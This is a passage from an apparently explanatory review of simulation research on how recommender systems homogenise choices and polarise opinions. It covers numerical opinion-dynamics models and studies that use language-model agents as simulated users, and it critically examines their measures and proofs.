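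The original pairing tends to show excess overlap, because a recommender that learns from choices will tend to treat people as similar when their choices already overlap. The pairs are therefore partly selected for the outcome being measured. They also change with each retraining and differ between recommenders. Pairing people by their true tastes gives pairs that stay fixed and are the same for every recommender, but this is only possible in a simulation, because no platform has a record of them.

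Users also don't benefit when like-minded people overlap less than they ideally would. When the group paired users by true tastes, random recommendations left like-minded users far below the ideal level of overlap. If two jazz fans never find the same excellent album, their listening stays distinct only because their recommendations were poor.

Pairing users at random avoids both problems, and Chaney and colleagues found excess similarity that way too. Winecoff and colleagues compared only the two ways of pairing similar users, so their criticism does not apply to this result. The findings could be reconciled if matrix factorisation blurs the boundaries between taste groups, so that people with the same tastes share less than they should and people with different tastes share more. Testing this would require running all three pairings in the same simulation.

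### Simulations as experiments

Winecoff and colleagues use the reversal to argue for a change in how researchers run simulations. Some simulations are meant to reproduce a particular place, such as the working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The Corps calibrated the model against measurements from the bay. Tests on it indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do great ecological damage. Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, resembles no real city, but it shows that one simple preference can be enough to divide a neighbourhood. Winecoff and colleagues regard most recommender simulations as closer to Schelling's. Above all, researchers need to run these like laboratory experiments, changing one thing at a time and agreeing on how to measure the result.

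They found little of that discipline in four well-known studies of filter bubbles. Chaney and colleagues, and a team led by Masoud Mansoury, traced the problem to the feedback loop. Aridor and colleagues, and a team led by Ray Jiang, traced it to users' own behaviour. Only the latter two studies model user psychology, but the four also measured different things, so nobody can say which difference produced the disagreement. Aridor's main measure was the distance between consecutive items in a user's history, while Chaney's was the overlap between users. Jiang's team tracked changes in each user's interests, and Mansoury's compared users with their earlier selves and men with women.

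Lucherini and colleagues propose that every study report a few core measures, and that researchers use shared software and publish their code. A simulation should be easier to replicate than an experiment on people, because the researcher controls everything in it, but the group needed months to replicate two published simulations. They add that papers rarely explain how the code was checked, although a faulty simulation may run without any sign of error. They also recommend reporting results with confidence intervals.

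Studies would be easier to compare if they used the same few measures, but those measures could still be wrong. Winecoff and colleagues accept that a young field benefits from looking at a concept in several ways. Reporting several measures from the same simulation, as the next model does, would allow both comparison and variety.

### More alike without becoming narrower

Two users can become more alike because both narrow to the same few things, or because both keep their range but shift it towards the same centre. Anwar and colleagues built a model to separate these cases by distinguishing inter-user diversity (how far users' average genres differ) from intra-user diversity (how widely each user ranges around their own average).

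Every item in the model has a quality $q$ and a position $g$ on a genre scale, and every user has a favourite position $p$. Consuming the item gives the user

$$q - |p - g|$$

Tastes and genres both cluster around 0, with a variance of 10. A user at 6 gets 99 from an item of quality 105 at position 0, and 100 from an item of quality 100 at position 6. A user at 0 gets 105 from the first item and 94 from the second.

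Users have only a noisy impression of each item's quality and genre. They combine it with any signal from the recommender, using weights learned in ten practice worlds. The simulation has 1,000 users and runs for 100 rounds, starting with 10 items and adding 5 each round. In every round, each user consumes the item that seems best, new or old, among those they haven't already consumed. Anwar and colleagues ran the simulation 15 times for each recommender.

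Four of the seven recommenders are reference points, which show users no signal, an item's true genre, its true quality, or both genre and quality. The other three use past consumption. The first shows how many people have consumed each item. The second is a form of collaborative filtering that gives more weight to consumption by similar users. The third shows both the plain and the weighted number. The table gives results relative to no recommendation and includes two recommenders that Anwar and colleagues designed afterwards.

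| Signal | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True genre | Higher | Lower | Stronger |
| True genre and quality | Higher | Lower | Stronger |
| True quality | Lower | Higher | Weaker |
| Past consumption (all three versions) | Much lower | About the same | Much weaker |
| Binned consumption (new) | Lower | Much higher | Much weaker |
| Skewed top pick (new) | Higher | Higher | Stronger |

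Collaborative filtering therefore made users more alike, as Chaney and colleagues found for random pairs. But it did so by moving users' averages closer together, and the typical user's range hardly changed.

This happens because popularity is a biased signal of quality. In the model, only about a sixth as many people have tastes close to 6 as close to 0, so an excellent item at 6 can have fewer consumers than a mediocre one at 0. Users take the higher count as a sign of quality and move towards the centre, which raises the count further.

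Average intra-user diversity stayed stable, but individual users changed in opposite directions. Users with unusual tastes ranged more widely than they would have without recommendations, because the popular items lay outside their usual territory. Mainstream users, whose tastes the recommender fitted best, ranged less widely because the popular items were already close to their favourites.

The pull on people with unusual tastes may be too strong in this model, because everyone weights the signals the same way. In reality, a fan of obscure music might learn to ignore the charts. But the pattern does not depend on a single mainstream, since Anwar and colleagues got the same results when tastes and genres formed two clusters.

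The reference points help explain the results of Aridor and colleagues. Their recommender reveals items' common values, much as the true-quality signal does here, and in both models this widens each user's range and brings users closer together. When the signal is past consumption, users still converge but their individual ranges no longer widen. The benefit that Aridor and colleagues found may therefore depend on a recommender that distinguishes quality from popularity.

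Full information made users range more widely and overlap more in Aridor's model, but range less widely and overlap less in Anwar's. The results differ because unaided users behave differently in the two models. In Aridor's, uncertainty keeps people close to what they have already tried. In Anwar's, people misjudge genres and stray from their tastes by mistake, and accurate information brings them back. The MovieLens findings support Aridor's account of how people choose films unaided, but people browsing unfamiliar material may be more like Anwar's users.

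### Widening each person's range

The first of the new recommenders, binned consumption, compares each item only with others of its genre. If $d$ is the number of people who have consumed an item, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for its genre, the signal is

$$\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Each album's score is the number of standard deviations by which its listener count exceeds its genre's mean. A folk album with 40 listeners, in a genre where the mean is 20 and the standard deviation 10, scores 2. A pop album with 420 listeners, where the mean is 400 and the standard deviation 40, scores 0.5. All users see the same scores, which direct them to the most popular items in every genre. Users' average choices became more alike, as with ordinary consumption counts, but each user's range of choices grew considerably. Users benefited about as much from their choices as they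 did with ordinary counts. They found better items than they would have unaided, but those items fit their tastes less well.

The other new recommender, skewed top pick, multiplies the user's impression of each item's quality by the item's distance from the centre of the genre scale, then recommends the top quarter of items. Mainstream users then explored unusual items on both sides of the centre, which widened their range without shifting their average. Users with unusual tastes stayed close to those tastes. But quality was much lower than with consumption-based signals, and users were about as well off as with no recommendations. A platform would also have to estimate each user's private impression of every item, which the simulation supplies.

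Anwar and colleagues don't say that either outcome is better in general. A news site, for example, might want its readers to have common ground and see a range of views, and binned consumption would suit that aim better than ordinary collaborative filtering.

Whether it would make readers less homogeneous depends on the definition. Anwar and colleagues define homogeneity as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{inter}^2 + \text{intra}^2}}$$

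where the two terms are inter-user and intra-user diversity. In the first section's example, the four listeners who all play the same two songs, at positions 1 and 9, have a homogeneity of about 0.06. For the two camps, one playing songs at 1 and 3 and the other at 7 and 9, it is about 0.11. By this formula, four people with identical playlists are less homogeneous than two camps with nothing in common. The formula measures how little of the genre scale the population covers. It is a poor measure of whether people behave alike, for which inter-user diversity and the overlap between users are better guides.

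### What is left of the claim

In all three models, recommendations make people's choices more alike across the whole population, but only Chaney's and Anwar's models support the specific claim about collaborative filtering. Even that claim describes a tendency of certain algorithms. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues found that one collaborative filter, NeuMF, made customers less alike. The evidence is much weaker for two stronger claims that are often made as well: that each person's range of choices shrinks, and that people with similar tastes become more alike than those tastes justify.

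How much of the convergence is harmful depends on why popular things are popular. If a film is popular because it is better, people who converge on it are partly correcting their own ignorance. If it is popular because it had one more pick than its rivals when the recommender was first trained, they are giving up something they would have preferred. The simulations based on real purchases and listening can't separate these cases. In both models by Barlacchi and colleagues, an item's appeal depends on how popular it already is, and no separate term represents its quality. The simulations can measure how much more alike people become, but they include no ideal level of similarity to compare this with.

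## How recommendations split or unite opinions

In the models so far, a recommender changes what people choose but not their tastes. If the platform switched it off, the B-lovers who had been accepting A would go back to B. When exposure also changes what people think, the effects can outlast the recommender. Someone who has read one side of an argument for a year may keep the resulting opinion after leaving the platform. There are also no fixed, true tastes for judging how alike people ought to be, because the recommendations help shape those tastes.

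Models of opinion change usually represent an opinion as a number, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). A rule then determines how each person's number changes in response to the opinions they encounter.

### Averaging with people who are close enough

Under the rule of bounded confidence, people take account only of opinions close enough to their own. In a simple version, everyone moves at the same time to the average of all opinions, including their own, that lie within a tolerance $c$:

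$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j(t), \qquad N_i = \{j : |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le c\}$$

With a tolerance of 0.45, five people who start far apart agree after three rounds:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Round 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Round 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
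| Round 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The person in the middle makes this possible. At the start, the people at opposite ends ignore each other but listen to the person at 0.5, and by the third round their opinions are close enough for them to listen to each other. Without the person in the middle, the other four would settle at 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose a recommender shows people only opinions within 0.2 of their own. They are as tolerant as before, but the first two see only each other, as do the last two, and the person in the middle sees nobody. Their opinions stop changing, leaving three groups at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. In this example, the split ends if the platform removes the filter. Both outer groups are still within 0.45 of the person in the middle, and all five agree three rounds later.

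Removing the filter may not be enough if people have meanwhile changed whom they follow. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) adds this possibility to a bounded-confidence model. The model has 500 users, who each follow about 15 others. From time to time, they drop an account they disagree with and follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

In these simulations, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved far apart when the recommender chose the posts closest to each user's opinion. When it chose posts by accounts that shared many contacts with the user, opinions usually moved apart before the network split. Opinion-based recommendations isolated individuals sooner, but they delayed polarisation across the population and made it stronger in the end. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms adjust the content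 of feeds early on and the structure of the network later.

A recommender can also favour similar opinions without hiding the rest. In a model proposed by Alina Sîrbu and colleagues in 2019, people are more likely to encounter those who think like them. If the chance of an encounter is inversely proportional to the distance between two opinions, the person at 0.2 in the five-person example meets the one at 0.1 in 61% of encounters and the one at 0.5 in 20%, instead of 25% each. People on opposite sides meet less often, and the person in the middle may join one side before the two sides are close enough to influence each other. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), the more personalised such recommendations are, the more they contribute to echo chambers.

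Daniel Geschke and colleagues simulated twelve ways of filtering information in 2019 and found that echo chambers arose even without algorithms. In the five-person example, lowering everyone's tolerance to 0.2 has exactly the same effect as the filter, so an observer who saw only the final opinions could not tell whether the platform had hidden the other views or people had ignored them.

Data from real networks offer partial support for bounded confidence. Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, estimated the opinions of Reddit and Twitter users from the sentiment of their posts or from fact-checks of the links they shared. They compared the range of opinions among each user's contacts with the range in randomly rewired networks. The real ranges were narrower, by about 0.6 standard deviations in two networks of replies, and the concentration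 was strongest among people who followed each other on contentious topics. But the study didn't track opinions over time, so it doesn't show whether people chose contacts who already agreed with them or grew more like the contacts they had, and only the second process involves averaging.

### Recommending people

Platforms also suggest whom to follow or befriend, which researchers call link recommendation. Two people with many friends in common often belong to the same circle, so suggestions based on shared friends can add links within a camp even if the algorithm has no information about opinions. A 2021 study of this effect by Fernando Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin found that linking highly similar users produces networks that worsen polarisation, according to a summary by Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*.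 Santos has since worked on a possible remedy with Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*.

The result depends on the network that the recommender starts from. The survey describes a simulation by Federico Cinus and colleagues in which the effect of recommending people disappeared or reversed if the network was already segregated or mainly linked people who disagreed. A segregated network already has most of the links that could isolate people further. New links can also reduce conflict between opinions, as in work by Wang and colleagues cited in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026).

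### Opinions with an anchor

In the bounded-confidence example, people forget where they started. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, their initial opinions keep pulling them back. The original model describes how people influence one another. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, put a recommender in place of the other people:

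$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_0 + b\,x_t + (1-a-b)\,u_t$$

Here $x_0$ is the user's initial opinion, $x_t$ the current one and $u_t$ the position of the recommended content. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how strongly the user holds on to each opinion. If the content stays at the same position $u$, the user ends up at

$$\frac{a}{1-b}\,x_0 + \left(1-\frac{a}{1-b}\right)u$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, the initial opinion counts for one third of the final one and the content for two thirds. Take two people who start at 0.4 and 0.6:

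| What the recommender shows | First person ends at | Second person ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Content at 0.5 to both | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Content that matches each person's opinion | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Content at the nearer extreme, 0 or 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Both people follow the same rule in every row, but they end up closer together, unchanged or much further apart depending on the content. In the second row, which is a perfect filter bubble, neither person's opinion changes. Under this rule, a recommender can make a user's opinion more extreme only by showing content more extreme than the user.

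Recommendations can make opinions more extreme when content comes only in opposing versions, and a recommender can gain clicks this way. In the simulations of *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), most runs left the user with a more extreme opinion than at the start. The effect was closely tied to how much the recommendations raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that the user clicked.

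### Large changes behind a steady distribution

Suppose half of a population is at 0 and the other half at 1, and initial opinions have no lasting weight. A platform permanently assigns each person at random to a stream of content at 0 or at 1, and everyone eventually adopts the position of their stream. Half of all the people have then switched sides, but the population is still evenly split, so surveys before and after would show no change in the overall split.

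Lanzetti and colleagues derive the general version, in which opinions and content both follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each user keeps receiving the first, randomly chosen item. As the weight $a$ of the initial opinion approaches zero, the final distribution of opinions approaches the initial one, while the average squared change in a person's opinion approaches $2\sigma^2$. With the weights from the previous example, the spread of opinions falls by about a quarter, and the typical individual change (the square root of the average squared change) is 0.94 standard deviations.

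This extreme case requires a recommender that ignores how people respond. The full model uses a better one, which repeats whatever has got the best response so far and tries something new at regular intervals. In simulations with this recommender, the settings that changed individuals most still tended to change the overall distribution least when initial opinions carried little weight. This pattern faded as initial opinions gained weight.

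Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to detect such changes, because comparing fresh samples from the population would miss them. In the two-stream example, people's opinions also become more predictable without becoming more uniform, because anyone who knows which stream a person receives can now predict that person's opinion.

### Consensus, camps and disorder in collaborative filtering

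In these examples, the recommender doesn't learn from other users. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, used methods from statistical physics to study one that does. Their users start with no preferences and repeatedly click on one of a set of items, which the model also treats as opinions. When it is user $u$'s turn, the probability of clicking on item $i$ is

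$$P_{ui} = \sum_v \frac{s_{uv}^{\alpha}}{\sum_w s_{uw}^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_{vi}^{\beta}}{\sum_j r_{vj}^{\beta}}$$

where $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between the click records of users $u$ and $v$, and $r_{vi}$ is the number of times $v$ has clicked on $i$. In effect, the recommender picks a user, who may be $u$, and then picks an item from that user's record. A larger $\alpha$ makes it favour users similar to $u$. A larger $\beta$ makes it favour the items that the chosen user has clicked on most.

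The outcome changes at $\beta = 1$. A user whose recommendations come only from her own record might have 55% of her clicks on item A and 45% on item B. If $\beta$ is 2, her next click has a 60% chance of being on A, so A's lead tends to grow until she clicks on nothing else. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the chance is 52.5%, and the lead tends to shrink.

Bellina and colleagues found three stable outcomes:

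| Outcome | Example settings | One user's clicks | Different users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.5$ | Spread evenly over all items | Have the same even spread |
| Consensus | $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 5$ | All on one item | Choose the same item |
| Polarisation | $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 5$ | All on one item | Form groups with different items |

Strong popularity weighting therefore makes each person predictable, and the similarity weighting determines whether people are also alike. In the disordered state, users are alike in the long run but unpredictable, like the radio audience in the first section. "Polarisation" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere, because the items have no positions and the groups are separate but not far apart.

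The textbook formula for this kind of collaborative filtering has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which puts $\beta$ exactly on its threshold. Giving popular items slightly more weight could move the system from varied clicks to lock-in. Bellina and colleagues also find a region on the boundary between disorder and polarisation where recommendations are personalised without trapping users.

The model reportedly reproduces the behaviour of Last.fm listeners well. This supports it as a description of how people listen to music, but they don't necessarily respond to political arguments in the same way. The model's users also have no tastes of their own and always follow the recommender, so the groups they form result from chance differences in their first clicks.

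Whether recommendations polarise users also depends on the type of collaborative filtering. The survey describes a related study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which nearest-neighbour filtering increased the diversity of clicks and did not polarise users, while matrix factorisation polarised them.

### A proof that both outcomes are inevitable

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that narrower recommendations and more similar users "will inevitably occur" in its model of confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what people already believe or like.

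Each user in the model has a taste for every category of item, with negative numbers for dislikes. The probability of a positive response to a recommended item is

$$\frac{(1+s)^k}{(1+s)^k + (1-s)^k}$$

where $s$ is the match between item and user, from −1 to 1, and $k$ is the strength of confirmation bias. At a match of 0.5, a user responds positively 75% of the time if $k$ is 1 and 99.6% of the time if $k$ is 5. A positive response moves the user's tastes towards the item, and a negative one moves them away.

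The proofs cover a much simpler version, in which friends have no influence and the average response is proportional to the match. This proportionality is a good approximation only for weak matches. Each round then multiplies a user's taste for a category by $1 + \lambda n$, where $n$ is the number of items in the category and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

The proof that two users become more alike applies only if both already prefer the same category strongly enough. With ten categories of equal size, each user must score at least 0.994 for that category, on a scale where 1 means having no other likes or dislikes, so the two users must be almost identical to begin with.

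Even for these users, the proof does not show that they become more alike. If all categories are the same size, each round multiplies every taste by the same factor, so someone who likes jazz twice as much as folk still does. The proof's measure of similarity rises because the numbers representing tastes get larger. If one category is bigger than the rest, taste for it outgrows all other tastes, and users who liked it at the start do converge. But users who disliked it at the start increasingly dislike it relative to everything else. The simplified equations therefore predict two opposed camps whenever both kinds of user are present.

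The proof that recommendations become less varied assumes that the categories a user's taste grows faster for are also recommended more, which isn't always true. For example, a catalogue might have 90 pop songs and 10 folk songs, and a user's taste might be 0.3 for pop and 0.954 for folk. At the degree of personalisation that Tang and colleagues use by default, about 75% of her recommendations are folk, but her taste for pop grows faster because 90 × 0.3 is more than 10 × 0.954. Her recommendations at first become more evenly mixed, so their entropy rises.

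The paper's simulations don't depend on these proofs. They start with user profiles from the review sites Ciao and Epinions and simulate the users' responses. On Ciao, stronger confirmation bias made recommendations less varied, made friends more alike and increased polarisation across the population. Reordering lists for variety reduced narrowing, raising the entropy of recommended categories by 15%, but it didn't reduce homogenisation, as users remained just as similar to their nearest neighbours. Giving less weight to friends with extreme tastes reduced the polarisation measure by 10% but made recommendations 8% less accurate. The simulations are better evidence than the theorems, though the tendencies they show vary with the settings.

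### Adding diversity

The simplest remedy is to mix in some content at random. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, illustrate it with a rule that has no anchor:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-w)\,x_t + w\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the position of the recommended content and $w$ is its influence. The recommender shows content at position 1 to users above 0.5 and content at position 0 to everyone else. One group of users starts between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other between 0.5 and 0.7. If $w$ is 0.1, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 reach 0.17 and 0.83 after ten steps, and they keep moving towards 0 and 1.

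To counter this, the platform shows content from a random position with probability $\varepsilon$. De Pasquale and colleagues report that at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, opinions fluctuate and the gap between the groups is less prominent. But the formula implies that the effect is weak at this level. For someone who stays above 0.5, the average position of the content is $1 - \varepsilon/2$, so opinions fluctuate around 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other. Random content can also push someone near the middle across 0.5 early on, which would narrow the gap between the averages of the two initial groups without making the population less divided.

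In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. This trade-off depends on their measure of engagement, which is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the content's position. A user at 0 who sees matching content at 0 therefore registers no engagement. Taken literally, the formula would reward a platform for showing everyone content at 1, which would unite the population at 1. They call their assumption a simplification and note that people also engage with content that offends them. They recommend going beyond random content. A platform could require a minimum exposure to each viewpoint and meet that minimum with items that suit the user in other ways.

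Schüepp and colleagues model a recommender that uses friendships to choose content. Their users follow a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule in which friends and recommended creators both influence them, and the creators adapt to their audiences. The recommender selects content close to the average opinion of everyone within $d$ steps of the user in the network, including the user, rather than content close to the user's opinion alone. Suppose the five people in the first example form a chain, each linked to the next. For the person at 0.2, the target is 0.2 at $d = 0$, 0.27 at $d = 1$, 0.4 at $d = 2$ and 0.5 at $d = 3$.

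In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, users formed distinct clusters around creators at $d = 0$. At $d = 6$ they clustered less, but the content was much further from their opinions. At $d = 3$ clustering fell sharply while satisfaction, measured by how close the content was to the user's opinion, stayed high. Clustering was also lower at $d = 3$ than at $d = 0$ in a test on a Facebook network of 4,039 people. That test used real friendships, but the researchers generated the opinions and gave similar ones to people in the same community.

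This recommender may reduce division by making people more alike, because it steers them towards a shared average. The silhouette coefficient, which measures clustering, compares distances within clusters with distances between them, so it would not change if everyone moved halfway towards the population's average. A low score could therefore mean either that opinions are spread widely and evenly or that people nearly agree.

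Recommending more varied content may help when the stock of content is fixed, but it can increase polarisation when creators adapt. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), spreading recommendations more evenly across creators made them less diverse and increased polarisation in the long run, while stronger personalisation reduced the tendency to polarise. This may be because creators who all reach the same mixed audience have less reason to remain different.

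### One opinion or several

Whether a population ends up with one opinion depends first on whether influence can still cross between its groups. A few people in the middle can be enough if both sides see them and take them seriously. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore views too far from their own, so showing them the other side does nothing, but showing them someone slightly closer to the middle can start a chain of agreement. If the recommender keeps the views apart, changing it can help, but less so once people have cut their ties.

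Contact between groups is not enough to unite their opinions if the recommender keeps pulling them in different directions. Opinions move together when everyone receives the same content and separate when groups receive content at opposite extremes. Between these cases, the outcome depends on how many positions the available content covers, because users who always receive the content nearest their own opinions gather around the existing creators. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that opinions settle in a model that includes collaborative filtering, and shows how the recommender's settings affect the maximum number of opinion clusters.

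People who are strongly attached to their initial opinions move little in either direction. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, people who start with different opinions never fully agree, however long they see the same content. The size of a recommender's effect therefore depends on how much weight people give to what it shows them. Modellers usually assume this weight, but field experiments on feeds can help to estimate it. The effect need not be large. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, personalisation increased polarisation even among simulated users who updated their beliefs rationally, but only slightly.

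## Simulations with language models as users

The opinion models in the previous section represent each post as a number, so two posts at 0.8 have the same effect on a reader even if one is a patient argument and the other an insult. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulations in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, replaces the numerical rule. The model receives a written description of a person and of what that person has just seen, and its reply determines what the simulated user does or thinks next.

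### From profile to opinion

*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented RecAgent, an early simulator of this kind. Each simulated user, or agent, has a profile with a name, age, job, personality and interests, and a memory that holds short summaries of its experiences. Experiences that recur move into long-term storage, and old or unimportant ones tend to drop out. On an agent's turn, the simulator combines the profile, the relevant memories and the current situation, such as a page of five recommended films, into one prompt. The agent can search, browse, click, chat with a friend or post to all its friends. The recommender then retrains on what the agents chose.

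Simulators need a further step to measure an agent's attitude. RecAgent prompts the agent for a score. Other simulators either have the agent pick a label such as "moderately in favor", which they convert to a number, or use a second model to rate the agent's posts.

Such agents can respond to wording. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, a study from October 2026, tested this by showing two versions of a post in favour of remote work to agents that leaned against it. The dismissive version ended with a remark that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. On a scale from −1 to 1, the polite version moved the agents towards the sender's view by 0.23 on average, and the dismissive one by only 0.06. A numerical model would need an extra term for tone, and the modeller would have to decide how large to make it.

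When language models stand in for users, nobody can inspect the rule by which they update their opinions. The study tested this rule for bias by giving three language models every combination of sender's and reader's opinion. Because the combinations were symmetrical, an unbiased reader's changes would average zero. GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable bias, but GPT-4.1-mini drifted in favour of remote work by 0.022 per post, and a DeepSeek model drifted against it by 0.029. If the DeepSeek drift stayed constant, it would add up to almost 0.6 over twenty posts.

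### Films and short videos

Wang and colleagues used RecAgent to study "information cocoons", their term for much the same thing as filter bubbles. They ran 50 agents for 50 rounds with matrix factorisation as the recommender. The entropy of the recommended film categories ended about 8.5% below its peak. Replacing one in five recommendations with a random film raised the entropy again, and giving each agent a friend with different interests raised it by less. Adding random films more often raised it further but made the agents less satisfied.

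They tested for conformity by having five well-connected agents watch a film and discuss it with their friends. After each round, agents scored the film from 1 to 10. The scores were at first spread fairly evenly from 3 to 8, but by the end they clustered at 6 and 7. The test did not depend on what the recommender showed, so this convergence came from conversation.

Agents with more friends changed their scores more often, which Wang and colleagues interpret as conformity. But their measure counts every change, including moves away from friends' opinions. A language model might also settle on a safe 6 or 7 after reading both praise and complaints, or just after being asked repeatedly. Agents who rescored the film without hearing from anyone would be a useful comparison.

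*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated filter bubbles on a short-video platform. Twenty agents each received five recommendations per round from a collection of more than 4,000 real videos. They saw only text about each video, such as its title, a tag and its categories. They could choose to watch, like, comment, save, skip or dislike, and the recommender, again matrix factorisation, was retrained on their responses.

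The entropy of what agents watched fell sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered when the profiles gave agents a motive for using the platform, such as entertainment or looking for information, but stayed low when the profiles contained personality scores instead. The severity of the filter bubble therefore depended on how the prompt described the user, and the study has no data on people to show which description is better.

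Sukiennik and colleagues also count how many agents are in a bubble, which they define as seeing fewer categories than the median agent. By this definition, no more than half of the agents can be in a bubble. If all twenty watched only football, the count would be zero, because none would be below the median. Entropy is the more informative of their two measures.

### Recommendation and polarisation among 100 agents

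The October 2026 study is a more controlled experiment. Its main simulations have 100 agents, each linked to about five others, and last 200 steps. At each step, one agent writes a post of one to three sentences about remote work, and its contacts read it. Each reader's prompt includes its current opinion, how stubborn it is and whether it is connected to the sender. The reader then chooses one of eleven labels, from "as strongly against as you can be" to the equivalent in favour. The simulator converts the label to a number from −1 to 1. Agents have no memory beyond their current opinion.

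The study compares two ways of applying a recommendation. Link recommendation adds 200 connections before the simulation starts, and every agent accepts them. Content recommendation leaves the network unchanged but shows each post to four agents outside the sender's contacts. Either way, the average post reaches about nine readers instead of five.

There are also two strategies for choosing whom to recommend. The first uses the Jaccard index, calculated from shared contacts instead of shared items. The second follows a random walk that starts at a user, moves from contact to contact and occasionally returns to the start. It recommends people the walk visits often. The walk favours links between people with similar opinions, giving each link the weight

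$$1 - \frac{|o_u - o_v|}{2}$$

where $o_u$ and $o_v$ are the two opinions. From a user at 0.6 with one contact at 0.2 and another at −0.6, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the walk moves to the like-minded contact two times out of three. The Jaccard strategy ignores opinions, but members of the same community start out with similar ones.

The study measures polarisation by the variance of opinions, which reaches its maximum of 1 when half the population is at each extreme. It measures extremity by the average distance from neutral. If everyone were at +1, extremity would be 1 and polarisation 0.

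Averaged over ten runs, polarisation ended at 0.64 without recommendations. All four combinations raised it by a statistically significant amount, between 0.05 (links chosen by shared contacts) and 0.12 (content chosen by the random walk). Extremity rose by between 0.10 and 0.12, from 0.80.

Part of the increase may have come from agents reading more posts. To check, the team stopped each simulation with recommendations once its agents had read as many posts as agents without recommendations read in 200 steps. This took about 113 steps on average.

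| With the same number of posts read | Polarisation | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Links, shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Links, random walk | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Content, shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Content, random walk | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The remaining differences in polarisation, 0.04 to 0.08, are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The study reports no significance tests for these differences. They all point in the same direction, but the evidence that the choice of whom to recommend affects polarisation is weaker than the evidence that recommendations as a whole increase it.

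The main pattern also appeared in a network of five tightly knit groups, where recommendations raised polarisation by 0.07 to 0.14. It generally held for other topics, such as public transport and online shopping, and for other language models. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought agents into contact with others who disagreed with them.

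More strikingly, the agents became extreme even without a recommender. Most opinions started well short of the extremes, yet the average distance from neutral ended at 0.80. The prompt probably contributed, because it describes the processes that drive polarisation. Agents are told that a post they agree with can strengthen their conviction and that a hostile post can push them further away. They are also told that they may be persuaded or keep their view, so the prompt doesn't dictate the outcome. But in the tests of single posts, 27% to 40% of the agents who read an opposing post did move further towards their own side, depending on the model.

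A different instruction can produce very different behaviour. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a fictional man called Noah for 20 rounds. The prompt told the agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions. With DeepSeek V3, the opinions followed a simple weighted-averaging rule almost perfectly. With Mistral Large and the same instructions, the fit was far worse, with a total error of 1.10 compared with 0.009 for DeepSeek. Both the prompt and the choice of model are therefore assumptions of a simulation.

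### Where numerical models failed to match

The October study argues that network structure affects language-model agents in ways that numerical models miss. It tests this with two camps of 20 agents, one entirely at −1 and the other entirely at +1. The chance of a link between the camps stays at 4%, while the chance of a link within a camp is 10%, 50% or 100%.

Repeated averaging ends in consensus in all three networks. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which people keep giving weight to their initial opinions, the expected level of polarisation does not depend on the number of links within camps. Under bounded confidence, the camps ignore each other if the tolerance is below 2, the distance between them. The language-model agents, by contrast, followed a different path in each network over 100 steps.

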